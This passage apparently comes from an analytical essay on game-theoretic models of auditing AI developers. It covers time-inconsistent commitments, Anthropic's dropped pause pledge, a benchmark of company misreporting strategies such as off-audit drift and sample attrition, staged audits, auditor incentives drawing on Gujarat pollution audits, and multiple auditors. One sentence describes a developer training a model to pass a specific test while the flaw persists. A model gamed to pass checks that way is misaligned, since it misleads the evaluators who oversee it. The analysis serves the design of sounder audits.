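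These accounts don't settle whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule or the company punished legitimate cooperation with an evaluator. METR published its report on the incident in late August, before the dismissals, so they can't have restricted what went into it. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals could affect later audits by making employees unsure what they may tell an evaluator. In the model, this would lower d, the chance that a deep review finds its target. An audit agreement could reduce the uncertainty by stating in advance what employees may share, how they should protect sensitive material, and who decides in doubtful cases. The auditor would then know when the developer was withholding something it had agreed to provide.

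## Repeated audits, changing models and the auditor's own incentives

In a one-round audit, the developer commits only to how it will release the model. In a multi-round audit, it also commits to how it will respond to each possible finding. By the time a finding arrives, the auditor has already made the choice that this second commitment was meant to influence, and the developer may prefer to respond differently.

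### A promise to withdraw a model

Suppose an auditor either blocks a release or allows it on condition that testing continues. In one release out of five, the later tests reveal a serious flaw, and the developer then withdraws the model or keeps selling it. The payoffs are invented:

| Outcome | Developer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor blocks the release | 0 | 0 |
| Release, no flaw found | 5 | 1 |
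| Release, flaw found, developer withdraws the model | −3 | 0 |
| Release, flaw found, developer keeps selling | 2 | −6 |

If the developer is certain to withdraw a flawed model, the auditor expects 0.8 from allowing the release and does so. The developer then expects 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 3 = 3.4. But once a flaw turns up, the developer gets 5 more by continuing to sell than by withdrawing the model. An auditor that foresees this expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.4 from allowing the release, so it blocks it and the developer gets 0. Game theorists call the developer's plan to withdraw flawed models time-inconsistent, because the developer does best to adopt it at the start and abandon it later.

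The developer's best commitment is to withdraw after only one in three bad findings, which leaves the auditor indifferent and gives the developer a payoff of about 4.07. No company could publish such a policy. Von Stengel points out that a party with a duty to act legally can't openly declare that it will violate that duty. A published policy of releasing a quarter of all models with safeguards missing would have the same problem.

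A deposit is one possible remedy. In *Stackelberg games with the third party* (2024), the leader pays a third party before a repeated game begins, and the deposit has to cover what the leader could gain by breaking its promise. In the duopoly with a price of 12 minus total sales, the leader earns 18 by keeping its promise and 20.25 by breaking it, so a deposit of 2.25 is enough. The withdrawal promise needs a deposit of 5. Someone would also have to decide whether a finding was serious enough to require withdrawal, and the developer could dispute that decision for months while the model stayed on sale.

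A developer may also gain from threatening actions that would hurt itself. *Information Compression in Dynamic Information Disclosure Games* (2024) gives a two-stage example in which only the leader sees the facts. The leader gets what it wants in the first stage by threatening to withhold information in the second, even though both sides would by then gain from sharing it. A developer could likewise threaten to close its systems to next year's audit. In a repeated game studied by Ling and colleagues, the leader extracts concessions by threatening to make every remaining round worse for both players, a threat that weakens as fewer rounds remain.

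The exact methods for the three-round audit assume that all such threats and promises are binding. If the developer would drop some of them, the SSE payoff is higher than what it can get. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (2022) shows that a leader with a restricted choice of commitments may even get less than its lowest payoff in the simultaneous game. A leader avoids this if it can also decline to commit, but Illinois requires large developers to publish a framework, which removes that option.

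### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's pledge to pause shows how such a promise can fail. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that the company's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy matched each level of model capability with required safeguards and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic dropped the pause pledge on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive argued unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" alone. It keeps some commitments that apply if competitors do the same.

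This is only partly a case of time inconsistency. A pause would always have been expensive if rivals carried on, so Anthropic could have foreseen the temptation not to pause. But Anthropic (2026) also gives reasons it says it had not expected. Governments had moved slowly. Tests also often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a promise that depends on a threshold binds a developer very little if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it.

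Anthropic changed the policy before reaching the higher capability levels, which is better for an auditor than a change after a bad finding, but may still have made later promises less believable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any laboratory's safety commitments.

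The policy and the models both change too fast for a yearly audit to keep up with. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. It also supported a long laboratory trial on biological risk, but found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. An auditor's finding about one model may therefore arrive when the developer is already deciding about the next. A useful commitment would have to state which findings carry over to later models.

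### Misreporting over twelve rounds

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports to an auditor in 12 rounds. The rounds represent six years of half-yearly reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The auditor commits to an audit policy, and the company then commits to a way of reporting. Unlike Burnat and Davidson's differentially private audit model, the July 2026 version of the benchmark does not specify payoffs or solve for an equilibrium.

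In each round, the company reports a figure between 0 and 1 and the number of cases behind it. If the auditor checks that round, it learns the true figure and flags the report when the two differ by more than

1.96 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

where m is the reported figure and n the number of cases. For a reported figure of 0.5, the limit is 0.031 with 1,000 cases and 0.098 with 100. The company can behave in five ways:

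- **Delay:** report the figure from two rounds earlier.
- **Drift:** add 0.05 to every figure.
- **Cherry-picking:** make five estimates and report the highest.
- **Attrition:** when the true figure is below 0.4, add 0.05 and cut the sample from 1,000 cases to 100.
- **Off-audit drift:** report honestly in the rounds that the auditor will check, and add 0.05 in the others.

The table shows the average number of rounds, over 30 runs, before the auditor flags a report. A run without a flag counts as 12 rounds. The true figure starts at 0.5, except in the attrition runs, where it starts at 0.3 so that the company uses small samples throughout.

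| Auditor's policy | Delay | Drift | Cherry-picking | Attrition | Off-audit drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One audit, in the sixth round | 10.1 | 5.0 | 5.7 | never | never |
| Every third round | 6.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 | never | never |
| Four random rounds, announced | 7.2 | 1.3 | 2.3 | never | never |
| Every third round, at least 500 cases required | 6.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | never |
| Two audits, then every round after a gap above 0.04 | 8.7 | 4.0 | 4.4 | never | never |

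The last two columns correspond to two gaps in the auditor's defences. Off-audit drift exploits unaudited rounds, and attrition exploits small samples, which make the margin of error wide enough to include a false figure. More frequent audits close the first gap but not the second. Requiring at least 500 cases catches attrition at the first audit, but it would also flag an honest company with only 300 users to report on.

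Off-audit drift works only because the company knows which rounds the auditor will check. When Burnat and Davidson kept the random schedule private, the auditor caught the company in all 30 runs. A company that misreported in every round lasted 1.3 rounds on average, and one that guessed the schedule lasted 2.1. An auditor should therefore announce how it draws the schedule but keep the schedule secret.

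These results probably make secrecy look more effective than it is. A company that guesses the four audit rounds at random and cheats in the other eight has only a 1 in 495 chance of escaping, while a company that cheats in a single round escapes two times in three. Burnat and Davidson did not test such a cautious company, and without payoffs the benchmark can't show which behaviour a company would choose. With sampling noise, the auditor's rule also flagged an honest company at least once in 17% to 20% of runs with four audits. A stricter rule lowered this to at most 6.5%, but with audits every third round it delayed the detection of cherry-picking from 2.7 rounds to 4.2.

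Predictable inspections can work if the company can't switch its compliance on and off. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) studies an agent whose compliance lapses at random times, but less often if it makes an effort. The principal gets the most compliance by inspecting at fixed intervals and pausing inspections while the agent admits to a lapse. A safeguard that takes months to build resembles this case, while a figure in a report is closer to the case Burnat and Davidson study.

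A missed audit can encourage violations. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) constructs a two-period equilibrium in which a company doesn't know whether its auditor has the capacity to audit it. In this equilibrium, the chance of an undetected violation in the second period is 12% after a clean audit and 83% after a missed one. An auditor with its own reasons to investigate is less likely to miss an audit. *Dynamic Monitoring* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) finds that a monitor's wish to gather data keeps it vigilant and lowers the rate of infractions.

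### Audits that unfold in stages

An auditor can also save work by looking for clues before it commits to a full audit. In *The Power of Initial Investigation in Audit Games* (AAAI 2026), Liu and Shen model this as a game and look for the auditor's SSE. The auditor, as leader, announces how it will investigate and audit a set of targets, and the other party chooses one of them for a violation. A quick investigation is more likely to turn up a clue there than at other targets, and the auditor then decides where to do full audits.

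Suppose an investigation produces a clue 40% of the time if there is a violation and 10% of the time if there isn't. An auditor that investigates a target and audits it only after a clue would catch a violation there with probability 0.4. If the violation is elsewhere, it would carry out only 0.1 full audits of that target on average. Without the investigation, it would need to carry out 0.4 on average to deter violations equally well. This also explains one of Liu and Shen's stranger results, that the auditor need not investigate the target it expects the other party to choose. A violation there would produce a clue 40% of the time, so the auditor would carry out 0.4 full audits on average whether or not it investigated first.

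The full problem is hard to solve because 50 targets can produce 2⁵⁰ combinations of clues. Liu and Shen therefore let each audit decision depend only on the clue at that target. To find the best such policy, they fix the violator's payoff, use a convex program to find the smallest audit budget that achieves it, and repeat this for other payoffs chosen by binary search. On random games, investigations saved far more audit resources than they used. The approach could suit an AI evaluator that runs quick automated tests on many behaviours before studying a few closely, although in Liu and Shen's model the audited party cannot react between the stages.

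After an auditor reports a flaw, the developer usually has a chance to change the model, and might train it to pass that particular test while similar prompts still trigger the flaw. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models this kind of evasion. A regulator commits to a detection technology, and a firm chooses whether to do something harmful. If the regulator detects and punishes the violation, the firm can pay to redesign it, and the regulator has to detect the new version from scratch. The game has three equilibria, in which the firm complies from the start, stops once the regulator recognises the harm, or keeps redesigning.

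Better monitoring can make the firm stop after recognition instead of redesigning endlessly, but only if the regulator's investment crosses a threshold. In an example with invented numbers, a violation earns the firm 1 a month until the regulator recognises it, a redesign costs 4, and each new sanction costs 2. Redesign is profitable if recognition takes more than six months. If the regulator cuts that time from ten months to seven, it has more cases to handle each year, but the firm still redesigns every time and the harm continues. If the regulator cuts it to five months, the firm stops after the first sanction.

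AI can also help the firm. If it halves the redesign cost in the example, the regulator has to recognise violations within four months. Jin and colleagues also find that false alarms matter as much as detection when people must review every alert and there are too few reviewers. This implies that a modest increase in automated testing for AI audits may generate reports without making models safer.

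### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the release example, the auditor loses 2 when it lets a fast release through. An auditor that depends on the developer for its next contract may lose more by objecting. Suppose a light review also improves the auditor's chances of repeat work, and it values that improvement at b. It is then willing to do a light review as long as p is at most (1 + b)/4. With b = 1, the developer can release half of its models fast, and with b = 3 it can release all of them. Paying the auditor b in cash would cost the developer more than it gained, since each unit paid raises the developer's payoff by only half a unit. Offering the prospect of repeat work costs the developer nothing extra if it has to hire an auditor anyway.

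The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had hired and paid their own auditors. The state could decertify a dishonest auditor, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards had not worked. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the cost of taking the measurements, and 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Auditors reported particulate violations at 7% of plants, while independent checks found them at 59%, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

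The experiment covered 473 plants over two years and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from choosing more honest auditors. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Gujarat adopted the reforms in January 2015.

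Duflo and colleagues can't separate the effects of the four changes but argue that they support one another. For example, repeat readings do little if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. Similarly, in the release example with b = 1, a 20% chance of a second check brings fast releases back to a quarter only if the auditor loses 20 for each fast release it missed.

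In 2026, the way developers choose AI evaluators looks more like the old system in Gujarat. The companies that made the White House pledge will each hire their own auditor, and OpenAI itself brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic appoints the outside reviewers of its risk reports. It wants experts with incentives to be candid and no major conflicts of interest, and it promises them a report with few or no redactions. In February 2026 it was still running pilots, because its models did not yet require outside review. Anthropic did not mention fees in its announcement. The Illinois ban on financial interests may not cover an auditor's hope of being hired again.

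| | Gujarat before 2009 | Gujarat experiment | Anthropic's outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | the plant | random assignment | Anthropic |
| Who pays | the plant | a central fund | not announced |
| What the auditor sees | the plant and its emissions | the plant and its emissions | the risk report, with few or no redactions |
| Check on the auditor | the state can decertify it | repeat readings, later linked to pay | the review is public |

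Random assignment and a central fund would be easy to copy, although there may be too few qualified evaluators for random assignment to make much difference. Repeat readings would be harder to copy. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet within a couple of weeks, but two competent AI evaluators may honestly disagree about a dangerous capability.

This difficulty also affects who should audit the auditors. *Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) models peer review and government inspection in financial auditing. Peer reviewers get a private signal about whether an audit failed and then decide how hard to check it, while inspectors get no signal but commit to a level of checking beforehand. Commitment matters because a reviewer who decides after the audit ignores how checking affects the auditor's effort, since that effort has already been made.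 Peer review works better only if the signal is informative enough, and costlier checks favour inspection. As long as tests of dangerous capabilities remain ambiguous and expensive, both results favour a fixed programme of inspections for AI auditors.

### More than one auditor

Adding a second auditor may not protect against a lenient one, because the auditors respond to each other as well as to the developer. Suppose two auditors review every release in the release example, and a deep review by either one blocks a fast release and spares both the damage. An auditor then gets a payoff of 2 from a light review whenever the other reviews deeply, so each would prefer that the other did the deep review.

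If the developer releases 30% of its models fast, a single auditor would review every release deeply. Two auditors may settle on an equilibrium in which one of them always reviews deeply, and the developer's payoff is 0.7. In another equilibrium, each auditor reviews lightly five times out of six, relying on the other to review deeply. Both reviews are then light 69% of the time, so more fast releases get through than with a single auditor, and the developer's payoff rises to 2.71.

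The developer therefore can't work out what a commitment is worth without knowing which equilibrium the auditors will reach. If both auditors randomise, each auditor's expected payoff includes products of the developer's probabilities and the other auditor's, so the problem can no longer be solved as a linear program. Das and colleagues note that the best commitment is hard to compute even with two followers.

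Their own model of benefit claims has a great many followers but can still be solved in time proportional to the square of the number of claim types. A claimant's payoff in that model depends on its own claim and the announced audit rates, not on what other claimants do. Auditors who examine separate parts of a system and answer only for their own part would come close to this independence. Dividing the work this way would also remove the temptation to rely on the other auditor.

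If the auditors or a regulator can make commitments too, the order of commitments matters. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) gives an example in which a player can cancel a threat another player would make by committing first, but not by committing last. To stop a developer from threatening to close its systems, a regulator would have to announce its response before the developer published its policy.
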